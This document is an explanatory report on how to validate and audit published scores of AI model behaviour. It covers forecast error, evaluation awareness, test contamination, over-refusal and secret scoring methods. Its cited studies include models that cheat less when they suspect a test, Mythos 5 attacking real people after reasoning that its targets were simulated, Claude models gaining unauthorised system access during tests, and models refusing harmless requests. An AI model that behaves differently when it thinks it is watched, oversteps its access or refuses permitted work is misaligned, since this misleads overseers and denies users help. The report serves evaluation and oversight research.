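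Forecasts are well calibrated if behaviours forecast at a given rate, such as 10 cases per 100,000 replies, occur on average at about that rate. The simulation's 11 forecasts for prohibited content were too low in total, adding up to 222 cases per 100,000 replies, while the actual rates add up to 312. A rank correlation cannot detect this error.

Williams and colleagues used a logarithmic score for their formal tests. For each behaviour, the penalty per reply is

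penalty = −[*q* ln *f* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *f*)]

A forecaster gets the lowest expected penalty by giving an honest estimate of the rate, so the score is hard to game. But the average penalty depends mostly on common behaviours. The simulation did worse than the assumption of no change on fabricated facts and better on extremism, and the loss was about 70 times as large as the gain. A scorer who cares about rare but serious harms should therefore also report ratio errors, and choose the main measure before seeing any outcomes.

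### Sources of error and missing traffic

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model does arithmetic with its web browser tool while acting as though it had run a search. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on users' messages from its own real conversations, so that any remaining difference between the two conditions came from the simulation. The simulation accounted for most of the biggest errors, and without its effect the largest would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software differences between the simulation and the real service, which they say they have since fixed.

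Agents are harder to simulate because their work depends on files and online services that change. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, a language model simulated the tools. When this model could consult the original session, the code at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services, a detector based on GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these aids, the figure was 11.6%. The simulation can therefore look realistic, but the study reports no outcomes for a new coding agent to check its forecasts against.

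Users' requests also change over time. For the typical behaviour, rates varied more from week to week within a model's deployment than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions may explain some of this. A criterion measured over a fortnight may therefore be out of date by the time a buyer uses it.

The researchers left out a great deal of traffic:

- conversations from users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data for improving its models
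- temporary chats and conversations with file attachments
- business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise
- requests sent through the API, the service on which other companies build their own products
- OpenAI's own employees and, in the main study, its coding agent Codex

The criterion excludes all conversations from helpdesks that companies build on the API, so even a perfect forecast for the included conversations might not apply to those companies' customers.

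### When behaviours are rare and traffic is private

The real-use behaviour that a score is meant to predict is itself labelled by a judge that can make mistakes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, treats its monitor's counts of cheating as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases.

Even with perfect labels, measuring a rare behaviour takes a very large sample. If a sample contains *k* independent cases, the standard error is roughly 1/√*k* of the rate, so a standard error of 10% of the rate requires about 100 cases. If the behaviour occurs once in 100,000 replies, finding that many cases takes about 10 million replies. If the simulation's extremism forecast came from about 200,000 replies, it was based on only two or three cases. A reviewer who sampled a million replies would have about a 10% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Williams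 and colleagues suggest sampling riskier conversations more often and then correcting for their overrepresentation.

Most scorers face a more basic problem, which is that they can't see developers' traffic at all. They have several partial substitutes.

WildChat is a public collection of anonymised ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, which users donated in exchange for free access. Williams and colleagues ran three models on 100,000 of these conversations. The average ratio error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. Results on WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning. For behaviours where the judge normally uses that reasoning, hiding it raised the error from 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance. WildChat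 may suit OpenAI's models better than others because it came from ChatGPT users.

**Incident records** are useful for severe failures, but calculating a rate from them requires the right denominator. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The company found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, a rate of one per 47,000. It missed the fourth, which was outside that set. It then searched about 481 million transcripts from testing and training and found no others as serious. That lowers the rate to one per 120 million, but Claude may have had no opportunity to gain such access in most of those transcripts. Neither rate estimates the risk to users, because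 none of the transcripts came from customer traffic.

A developer can let a scorer read transcripts under agreed conditions. Anthropic found its fourth incident while assembling transcripts to share with METR. The developer could instead run the scorer's judge on private conversations and return only the counts, provided that the scorer decides how to sample them and can check some of the labels.

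Buyers may have better data than any scorer. A company that already uses one of the scored models can label a random sample of its own conversations, with its customers' permission, and check whether the published score roughly predicted how often the behaviour occurred.

### Models that recognise a test

A score can fail to predict behaviour in real use even if the test items perfectly match what users ask, because the model may act differently when it suspects a test. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) describes AISI's pre-release testing of models. In the December 2026 results, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends) in 96% of cases.

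Suspicion of being tested is much less common in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for explicit statements that it was in an alignment test. Such statements appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of replies in two groups of traditional alignment tests, but in only 0.018% of real conversations. When a separate copy of GPT-5.2 was given complete transcripts and asked to identify the tests, it labelled at least 98.9% of the traditional test transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real ones. The rates for the simulated conversations were much closer to those for real use, within a factor of 2.6 on every measure.

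To see how suspicion can distort a score, suppose that a model cheats in 1% of tasks when it suspects a test and in 6% when it does not. If *s* is the share of tasks on which it is suspicious,

cheating rate = *s* × 1% + (1 − *s*) × 6%

If the model suspects it is being tested on 60% of test tasks and 5% of real tasks, it scores 3.0% on the test but cheats in 5.75% of real tasks. A second model that cheats in 4% of tasks in both settings would get a worse test score, even though it cheats less in real use.

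| | Rate when suspicious | Rate when not | Test score (60% suspicious) | Rate in use (5% suspicious) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 6% | 3.0% | 5.75% |
| Model B | 4% | 4% | 4.0% | 4.0% |

Model B's score is accurate no matter how suspicious the model is. The error in a score is the difference in suspicion between test and use, multiplied by the effect of suspicion on behaviour, so a high rate of suspicion alone does not invalidate the score. AISI's 96% rate of suspicion is a strong reason to look for an effect on Mythos 5.2's behaviour, but it does not measure the size or direction of any effect.

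cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, makes the same complaint about Anthropic's own report on the model. Anthropic examined signals inside Mythos 5.2 and concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts. But according to cheema, the company offers little or no estimate of how the choices changed. The 43% and the 96% also measure different things, so they don't conflict.

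### Does suspicion change behaviour?

To find out whether suspecting a test affects how often a model cheats, it is better to vary the suspicion while keeping the task the same. Simply comparing suspicious runs with the rest cannot show this, because a crude, implausible temptation may make a model both more suspicious and less likely to cheat. Suspicion and cheating would then be correlated even if suspicion had no effect.

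In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice added one line to the start of a task that offered an easy way to cheat, telling the model that the environment was "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% with the line, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The effect on Fable 5.2 is large, but it comes from a single task and a few days' work that peralice describes as tentative. Fable 5.2 may also have suspected it was being tested in some runs without the line, in which case the full effect of suspicion would be larger.

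Other experiments give mixed results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being in a test changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which the same kind of change had at most small effects on open-weight models' answers.

Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B complied with requests from the FORTRESS benchmark 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it reasoned that the user was testing its limits. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of ability could therefore score worse than its behaviour in real use would warrant.

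*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 open-weight models on the same harmful requests with different introductions. The models complied with 18.0% of the requests in their original form. Telling the models that the situation was real reduced compliance to 12.2%, and telling them that a grader would assess the response reduced it to 13.2%. Both introductions may simply have made the models more careful.

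On average, the models that Nayan and colleagues tested became safer when told that the situation was real. These results don't support their general description of safety scores as optimistic upper bounds on how safely a model will behave in use. But the effect varied widely, and presenting the requests as hypothetical raised compliance by 30 points in one small model. A scorer should therefore measure the effect for each model and report its direction. It could do this with pairs of items that differ only in whether they include the features that give a test away.

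### Evidence about response processes

A scorer may also want evidence about response processes, meaning how a model arrived at its answers. Testers can ask people to think aloud, but for language models this evidence comes mostly from the reasoning that many of them write before answering and from signals inside the model.

Written reasoning is easy to read but often incomplete. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that each of six open-weight models had an internal signal that distinguished test prompts from real ones. Given one prompt of each kind, the signal would identify the test prompt over 70% of the time. Yet when the models answered 1,000 test prompts three times each, at most 6.1% of any model's responses contained any hint that it suspected a test. The strength of the internal signal hardly predicted which responses contained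 such hints, with correlations below 0.19. A low rate of stated suspicion is therefore weak evidence that a model can't recognise the test.

Suppressing statements of suspicion does not necessarily solve the problem either. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to add type hints (optional notes about what kind of data a program expects) more often in tests than in real use. They then resampled one model's reasoning until no stated suspicion remained, and a difference of 7.0% persisted. In a smaller model, the remaining difference was 65.3%. Because these models were deliberately trained to behave differently in tests, the experiment shows that the difference can survive without any stated suspicion, but not how often this happens in ordinary models.

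Internal signals can also mislead, because test prompts often have a recognisable format and a signal may respond to that format even when the model hasn't recognised a test. Heidari and colleagues reduced this risk by finding the signal with pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they mentioned a test. When Nayan and colleagues directly asked models to distinguish tests from real use, several did well on ordinary transcripts but fell to about chance once the researchers made format independent of purpose.

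A model can also justify its actions with bad reasoning. During an AISI test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

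For this reason, Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A scorer who threw out every run in which the model voiced suspicion would lose cases like these. It is better to keep all the runs, report how many contain such suspicion, and give the rate of the behaviour with and without those runs.

Reading a model's reasoning may also become less informative. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than they expected. Their paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, is the technical report behind AISI's December findings.

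### Leaked test items

A score also loses its predictive value if the model has already met the test items in training, a problem known as contamination. This need not involve any intention to raise the score, since developers collect training text from the web and published items may be in it. (Deliberate training to improve a score belongs with the effects of publishing it.)

Test items can also enter training data indirectly. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) points out that a model writing training material for another may pass on test content it has memorised. Descriptions of a test may also affect a model's score. Heidari and colleagues cite the paper *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer*, which suggests that contamination and evaluation awareness can overlap.

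Developers often look for contamination by searching the training text for strings of words from the test, but *SHELF* (2026) cites research showing that this check misses reworded items. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains that the usual training measurements can't distinguish a contaminated model from one that has really improved. Detecting contamination therefore requires something external to training, such as withheld versions of the items or new items written after the developer collected the training data.

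Scorers can write new items to match the published ones. *SHELF* describes a mathematics test for which researchers did this, and some models' accuracy was up to eight points lower on the new questions. Suppose that a model cheats on 4% of 500 published items and 9% of 500 new ones. The difference is 5 points, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 8, so it is probably not due to chance. But the new items might be more tempting. To check, the scorer can run both sets on an older model whose training ended before the published items appeared. If that model cheats on 8% of the published items and 9% of the new ones, the difference in temptation accounts for about 1 point, and contamination could explain the other 4. The margin of error on those 4 points is about 4.6 if the results are independent, so the scorer would need more items before concluding that contamination affected the score.

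Keeping the items private reduces the risk of leaks but does not remove it, because a scorer who tests a model through its developer's online service has to send the items to the developer. A contract that forbids the developer from keeping them or training on them helps, as does replacing some in every round. The scorer can keep a few items unchanged to link each round to the last, and compare results on old and new items each time.

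## Examining the effects of publishing and using the score

A published score can change the behaviour it measures. Developers train their models to do better on the test, buyers switch models, and some of the effects fall on people who have never heard of the score. Evidence about these effects is called consequential evidence. Theorists have argued since the late 1980s about whether it is relevant to validity.

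### The dispute over consequences

Messick counted consequences as part of validity because nobody can judge how well a test serves its purpose without looking at what happens when people use it. But he thought harm counts against validity only when it comes from a flaw in the measurement, such as a missing part of the construct or an irrelevant influence on scores. When an accurate test revealed a real difference between groups and bad outcomes followed, he treated those outcomes as a problem of social policy.

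The education researcher W. James Popham agreed that testers should study consequences but objected to calling this validity. *A Misunderstood Grail* (Popham, 2008) defines validity as the accuracy of an inference from a score to a test taker's status, and separates this from a second inference about what caused the score, such as good teaching. For a language model, the first inference might be that it refuses 98% of a certain kind of request, and the second that its developer's safety training works.

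Borsboom and Wijsen (2016), in *Frankenstein's validity monster*, distinguish three questions: whether a test measures the attribute, whether there is good evidence that it does, and whether anyone should use it. They call the first a matter of truth and the last a matter of ethics. An IQ test does not become more accurate because society benefits from it, and accurate measurement cannot make up for an unethical use. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, says that nobody has produced the single combined judgement that Messick called for.

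Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, defends the broader definition with a court case. In 1971 the US Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power, which used intelligence tests to select employees for better jobs. The tests had a discriminatory effect on Black workers, and the company had no evidence that they were related to job performance. The tests might have measured intelligence well and still been unsuitable for that decision. Shepard argues that the public takes "valid" to mean adequate for a purpose, so experts who use a narrower meaning would mislead them. This is a good argument in the case of behaviour scores, since most of their readers are not testing specialists.

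The disagreement matters less in practice than it may seem. Newton and Baird (2016), in *The great validity debate*, report that no contributor to a journal issue on the subject denied that testers must evaluate how people use scores. The contributors disagreed about whether the word "validity" should cover that work. A scorer can therefore collect evidence about what a score measures and evidence about how people use it, and report the two separately.

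The 2014 *Standards*, in the chapter *Validity*, take a position close to Messick's. A bad effect counts against validity only if someone can trace it to a flaw in what the test measures. Suppose a hiring test requires advanced reading skills for a job that involves little reading, and it rejects more applicants from one group. The effect comes from an irrelevant skill, so the test is not a valid predictor of performance for all groups. Now suppose a personality test predicts performance well, but applicants feel it invades their privacy. The employer may decide to drop the test, but its predictions are still valid.

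Even Cizek accepts that a bad effect can occasionally expose a flaw in a measure. In one example, men packed golf balls more slowly than women because the assembly line was so close to the workers that those with longer arms felt cramped. The difference was evidence that arm length was affecting a measure of packing speed. Scorers can use the same reasoning when a behaviour score has an unwelcome effect.

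### When developers train towards the score

Chatbot Arena is a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It measures general preference rather than a particular behaviour, but its influence on developers is unusually well documented. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

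"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that a few developers could privately test many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. In a simulation, choosing the best of ten versions raised the Arena score by about 100 points.

The same practice would distort a behaviour score even if all the versions were identical. Suppose an agent cheats in 4.1% of runs, and its score has a standard error of 0.6 points when the scorer repeats the test on the same scenarios. A developer that published the lowest of ten scores could expect to report about 3.2%, because the lowest of ten will be about 1.54 standard errors below the average. Using new scenarios for each version would increase the distortion, because the scores would vary more.

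Singh and colleagues also found that raising the share of Arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. They interpret such gains as overfitting, or improvement specific to the test, but some of the gain could also benefit people who ask Arena-style questions. Results on other kinds of request are needed to distinguish overfitting from useful improvement.

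The researchers disclose that several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and that they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models was appearing less often than its rivals.

Whether training towards a score counts against its validity depends on how far the improvement extends beyond the test. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) warns that a model can learn to write "I may be wrong" while staying just as overconfident, or refuse a harmful request but comply when it is slightly reworded. An honesty score that rises because of such phrases has a flaw that Messick would call irrelevant easiness. If the model becomes more honest in conversations unlike the test, the score has had the effect its publisher should want.

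The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) grades companies, not models, and encourages them to raise their scores by listing changes that would improve future grades "with relatively modest effort". It suggests, for example, that Anthropic publish its full whistleblowing policy. Publishing the policy would raise the score because the index gives credit for doing so, but showing that the company had become safer would require more evidence.

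### When models refuse harmless requests

A developer can reduce harmful responses by making a model refuse more requests of every kind. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that, across 32 systems, models with higher safety scores also tended to refuse harmless requests more often (rank correlation 0.89).

This correlation does not show that publishing safety scores caused the refusals. Developers may also have been worried about lawsuits, bad publicity or real misuse. Stronger evidence would come from training two copies of a model, one rewarded only for refusing harmful requests and the other also rewarded for answering harmless ones. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes a reward of the second kind. On harmless prompts, it averages a helpfulness rating with GPT-5-mini's classification of whether the model refused.

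By the test in the *Standards*, over-refusal counts against a score called "safety" that includes only responses to harmful requests. Most people consider telling harmful requests from harmless ones part of safe behaviour, so the score underrepresents the construct. A score presented only as "refusals of harmful requests" could encourage the same over-refusal and still be accurate. Its publisher would still have good reason to add harmless requests and avoid weights that reward refusing everything.

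*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes refusals that a model writes from blocks by the provider's filters, which can act before or after the model replies. On OR-Bench-Hard, a filter blocked 17.4% of the harmless prompts sent to Claude Opus 5 and the model refused another 6.2%, so the filter caused almost three-quarters of the over-refusals. Blaming the model's training for the whole 23.6% would be a mistaken inference of Popham's second kind, and retraining the model would leave most of the over-refusals in place.

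*Blind Refusal* points out that over-refusal tests usually count a refusal as mistaken only if the request is plainly safe. They leave out requests to get around an unjust or absurd rule, even though helping with these may be right.

### When buyers rely on a score for an untested use

Buyers have to justify any new use of a score, but the *Standards* also require the scorer to warn them against common or likely interpretations that nobody has checked. Many benchmarks give buyers little warning. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 72 (34%) specified which risks they left out.

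Even an accurate score can be a poor basis for a decision. The *Standards* give the example of a school district that tests children's readiness for kindergarten and turns away those with low scores. The test may correctly predict who will do well there, but the children turned away might benefit most from attending. Similarly, a refusal score might correctly identify the model that refuses the most harmful requests without showing which model would help a school's pupils most.

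The review of safety benchmarks also shows how a model's exposure to a type of request affects the result. It multiplies the share of requests that a model does not refuse by how common that type of request is:

expected frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

The table applies this to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, using refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and request shares from WildChat.

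| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of requests | Not refused, per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

The last column is calculated from the formula. The paper instead prints about 1,150 for violence and 120 for sexual content, which do not match its own inputs. In the corrected figures, the model refuses sexual requests slightly more often than violent ones but lets through about six times as many sexual requests. These figures hold only if the model refuses real requests as often as benchmark prompts, which may not be true, and they do not measure how harmful each response is.

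A company with different customers would need different request shares, and preferably its own tests. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that when a model is evaluated for use in a particular business, the business should learn how the model performs in that setting, but not the developer's trade secrets. It proposes the same rule for procurement and insurance evaluations.

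### Whether developers fix what evaluators find

Scorers often hope that publishing bad results will lead developers to fix the problems. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) looks for public evidence that this happens. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026. They classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard.

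Of the 211 findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. To count, a response had to be a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, that the company publicly linked to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211, but only one case involved binding action.

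The 86% probably overstates how often companies do nothing, because a company that fixes a problem without announcing it counts as not responding. Even so, a scorer who claims that publication makes models safer cannot assume it does. The *Standards* require anyone who recommends a test for such an indirect benefit to explain why they expect it and provide evidence.

The Arena study suggests that developers do respond to scores when a high rank is valuable. Publishing an adverse finding may put less pressure on developers than publishing a ranking, but the two studies are too different to show this.

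### Unequal effects across languages and groups

An average can improve while some users see no benefit. Suppose 95% of a chatbot's conversations are in English, where it gives harmful advice 1.5% of the time, and 5% are in Swahili, where the rate is 11.5%. The overall rate is 2%. If the developer trains the chatbot to do better on an English test and cuts the English rate to 0.5%, the overall rate falls to about 1%. The Swahili rate is still 11.5%, which is now 23 times the English rate, up from about 8 times.

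This concern is realistic because so much testing is in English. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) assembled 101,955 reported results for 5,816 models and found that English-language benchmarks were overrepresented. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* also found that safety benchmarks rarely incorporate research on harms to vulnerable groups.

A score that is valid in one language may not be valid in another, even if the items are translated. Wallach and colleagues note that the meaning of an abstract concept can be contested across cultures and languages, and that testers need to re-examine validity in each new context. A judge used to one language might mistake a polite formula in another for flattery. For each language, the scorer should therefore have speakers review the items and check the judge's error rates.

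A valid test can produce different scores for different groups. If a model flatters Swahili speakers more often, for example, the test should show it. The difference counts against the score if it comes from bad translations or a biased judge, or if the scorer presents an English result as applying to everyone.

### A monitoring plan

Before publishing, the scorer should write down the intended effects and what would count as failure. For a sycophancy score, the scorer might predict that users of low-scoring models will receive a third less flattery within a year, with no increase in unhelpful criticism. Cizek recommends using programme evaluation methods, such as identifying everyone affected and comparing costs with benefits. If the scorer advises buyers directly, it could show the score to a random half of them and later compare how much flattery the two groups' users receive. This would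 separate the effect of the score from improvements that would have happened anyway.

Hidden items can detect score inflation, meaning improvement on the test that does not extend to similar requests. The scorer writes published and hidden items from the same domain map and compares how much a developer's models improve on each:

inflation = improvement on published items − improvement on hidden items

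If the sycophancy rate falls from 12% to 4% on the published items but only from 12% to 9% on the hidden ones, 5 points of the 8-point drop on the published items are inflation. With 1,000 separate items of each kind in each round, the margin of error on that 5-point estimate is about 3.6 points, so the inflation is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Hidden items lose their value if developers can test against them repeatedly. Even without seeing the items, a developer can learn from the scores which changes raise them, a problem that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls adaptive overfitting. The scorer should limit the number of submissions and publish every result. Singh and colleagues recommend both measures for Chatbot Arena, suggesting, for example, a maximum of three versions per developer at a time.

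User surveys can find effects that the test was not designed to detect. The scorer could ask users whether the model recently refused a reasonable request, and ask buyers what they used the score to decide. Estimating a 5% rate of such refusals to within 2 percentage points takes about 460 randomly chosen users, and about 460 more for each language or group that the scorer wants to report separately. Surveys will miss much flattery and deception, so the scorer also needs labelled conversations for these behaviours.

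If a survey shows a harmful effect, the scorer should look for the cause before changing anything. For example, complaints about refusals could increase because of a new filter, a different mix of users, or developers training towards a test with too few harmless requests, and only the last is a reason to change the test.

### When to retire a test

Tests also become less useful over time. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which showed high or very high saturation. In that study, saturation means that the leading models' scores are too close together to separate reliably, which can happen well below a perfect score. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* describes the older over-refusal tests as nearly saturated for the recent models it examined.

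The scorer should set a retirement rule before the test becomes popular, because a well-known leaderboard is hard to give up. A reasonable rule would stop ranking models by a test if any of the following occurs:

- In two successive rounds, paired comparisons cannot separate any of the five leading models.
- Inflation accounts for more than half of the improvement on published items.
- The score no longer predicts the behaviour in real use better than the previous model's rate does.
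- The scorer traces a serious harm to a flaw in the test and cannot fix it.

These thresholds are judgements, and a score used for high-stakes decisions may need stricter ones. A saturated test can still be useful as a basic check. If every leading model refuses all 100 plainly dangerous requests in a test, the test cannot rank them, but a new model's failure would still be important to know about. The scorer can therefore keep running the test and report only whether each model passes.

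### The cost of withholding an imperfect score

Without a good score, buyers still have to choose a model, and they may rely on price, reputation or the developer's own claims. An imperfect test can be worth using for one group but not another. *Consequences Validity Evidence* (2025), a guide to educational assessment, compares tests to mammograms, which produce false alarms that lead to anxiety and unnecessary biopsies. Most experts still consider annual screening beneficial for women aged 50 to 74, but current evidence suggests that it is less useful for younger women.

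Messick also recommended weighing a test against the alternatives. Suppose a buyer is choosing between two models, one that flatters users in 4% of conversations and one that does so in 8%. Choosing at random gives an average of 6%. Using a score that identifies the better model 65% of the time lowers this to 5.4%, or 600 fewer flattering conversations per 100,000. But if developers have trained their models to the test so successfully that the score identifies the better model only 40% of the time, the average rises to 6.4%, and the buyer would be better off choosing at random.

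Criticism of a weak test can also do harm if people take it as a reason to stop testing. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* acknowledges that opponents of safety evaluation could use its findings to argue for this, although it aims to improve the tests. A scorer who doubts a result can often publish it with a narrower claim instead of withholding it.

The case for publishing a result is especially strong when the developer wants to withhold it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers agreements that let a developer block publication of an outside evaluator's report. Such agreements may persuade more developers to take part, but they can leave the public knowing only that a review occurred. In contrast, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report* and let it publish without their approval.

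## Auditing a score whose method is secret

Most of the checks described so far need the test items, the judge or the saved responses, and scorers often keep some of these secret. Gray Swan, for example, keeps its items private to keep them out of models' training data. An auditor, meaning anyone outside the scorer who checks its work, can still learn a good deal, depending on what the scorer lets them see or do.

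### The Houston ruling on secret teacher scores

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated teachers partly by a "value-added" score, which compared their students' progress on standardised tests with the state average. The software company SAS calculated the scores and treated its method as a trade secret. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective based on these scores. A teachers' union and nine teachers sued.

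In the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, Judge Stephen Smith writes that the school district did not verify teachers' scores and admitted that teachers could not reproduce their own. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores either, despite seeing far more of the computer code than any teacher could. Correcting one teacher's data would have meant rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which could have changed everyone else's score. A teacher would therefore have needed the data behind all the scores to verify one.

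Smith considered two questions separately. One was whether SAS had calculated a score correctly, by its own rules and from the right data. Teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation", so Smith let their claim of unfair procedure go forward. The main precedent concerned two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have their urine samples retested because the samples no longer existed. An appeals court had held that a description of the laboratory's general methods was no substitute for retesting.

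The other question was whether the scores measured effective teaching. Smith dismissed the claim that using them was irrational, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", and one of the teachers' experts had agreed that the scores correlated with teachers' effect on test results. The ruling therefore doesn't establish whether the scores were valid. According to the National Education Policy Center's *Houston Lawsuit Update, with Summary of Expert Witnesses' Findings about the EVAAS*, the teachers also argued that the student tests did not match the curriculum. Someone could check that complaint by comparing the tests with the curriculum, without seeing SAS's formula.

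Smith did not order SAS to reveal its method, holding instead that the proper remedy for a public agency in this position is "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The district settled later that year. It agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores they could not independently test or challenge, according to the American Federation of Teachers' press release *Federal Suit Settlement*. It also paid $237,000 of the union's legal fees, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017).

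The constitutional right in this case protects people from public bodies, so the ruling does not require a private scorer to disclose its method or a private buyer to ignore a score whose method is secret. Smith's two questions are still the right ones for an auditor to ask about a behaviour score, and answering them requires different kinds of access.

### Four levels of access

| Access | What an auditor can check | What the auditor cannot check |
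|---|---|---|
| Published pages only | Whether the claim fits the stated definition, whether the figures agree with one another, and how precise they are | Whether the items fit the definition, how often the judge is wrong, and whether the runs took place as described |
| Querying the scored models | Whether a new test built from the same definition ranks the models in a similar order | Which test is at fault if the two disagree |
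| Submitting responses for scoring | The judge's error rates, and whether names, length or tone affect its verdicts | Whether the items cover the behaviour, and how the scorer ran the models |
| Confidential access to items, judge and logs | The content of the items, the labels on real test responses, and any runs the scorer left out | Whether the score predicts behaviour in real use, which takes data from outside the test |

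An auditor should work through the levels in this order because the early checks are cheap and can make the later ones unnecessary. If the published figures contradict one another, the scorer has to explain the contradiction before anyone pays for a parallel test.

### Checking the published figures

The auditor begins by recalculating the scorer's published figures. For a public competition in November 2026, in which participants tried to make models misbehave, Gray Swan reports 157,308 successes in 5.7 million attempts and a success rate of 2.8%. Dividing the successes by the attempts gives 2.76%, which rounds to the reported rate, but this calculation can't show whether the successes were real.

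An auditor can check a score more strictly if it is an average. Faisal reports that Gray Swan publishes cheating results by environment as well as overall. If an environment's rate is the average of its scenarios, each model's overall score should be the average of its 11 environment rates, weighted by the number of scenarios in each. An auditor who doesn't know those numbers can search for 11 whole numbers that add up to 25, the total number of scenarios, and reproduce the overall scores of all 20 models. If no set works, even allowing for rounding, something else is affecting the score.

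Published scores also put bounds on the judge's error rates. If a judge flags real cases more often than non-cases, the expected score lies between its false positive rate and its true positive rate. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 0.8%, so the judge's false positive rate on Astra's runs is probably not much higher than 0.8%. Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 62.8%, so the judge probably catches at least about 63% of that model's cheating. Sampling error loosens both bounds, and neither applies to other models, because the judge's accuracy may differ between models. The bounds also don't show how much of Astra's cheating the judge misses, since a judge that caught none of it would also produce a very low score.

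The auditor should save dated copies of the pages that report scores, because pages change. Gray Swan keeps a changelog and invites readers to report errors. If a score in a saved copy differs from the current one and the changelog doesn't list the change, the auditor can ask Gray Swan why that score changed.

### Rating the evidence with a rubric

Outsiders can also rate the evidence for a claim using only published papers. Uuk and colleagues did this in their October 2026 review of 19 studies of properties that could lead to humans losing control of AI, such as deception, reward hacking and self-replication. Three of them independently rated each study against a fixed list of questions and settled disagreements by majority vote. The questions fell into three groups:

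- **Construct validity.** Does the study clearly define the property? Do its results correlate with other measures of that property? Could it be measuring something else?
- **Content validity.** Does the test miss important aspects of the property or overemphasise some of them?
- **External validity.** Are the models and tasks too narrow a sample, or the conditions unrealistic? Could evaluation awareness have affected the results?

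Each group received a rating of "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". A single "insufficient" made the study's evidence "speculative". Otherwise, the evidence was weak if most ratings were "proceed with caution" and strong if most were "reasonable". Some studies covered several properties, so there were 25 verdicts in all. Sixteen were weak evidence that models have the property, four were weak evidence against, one was strong evidence against, and four were speculative.

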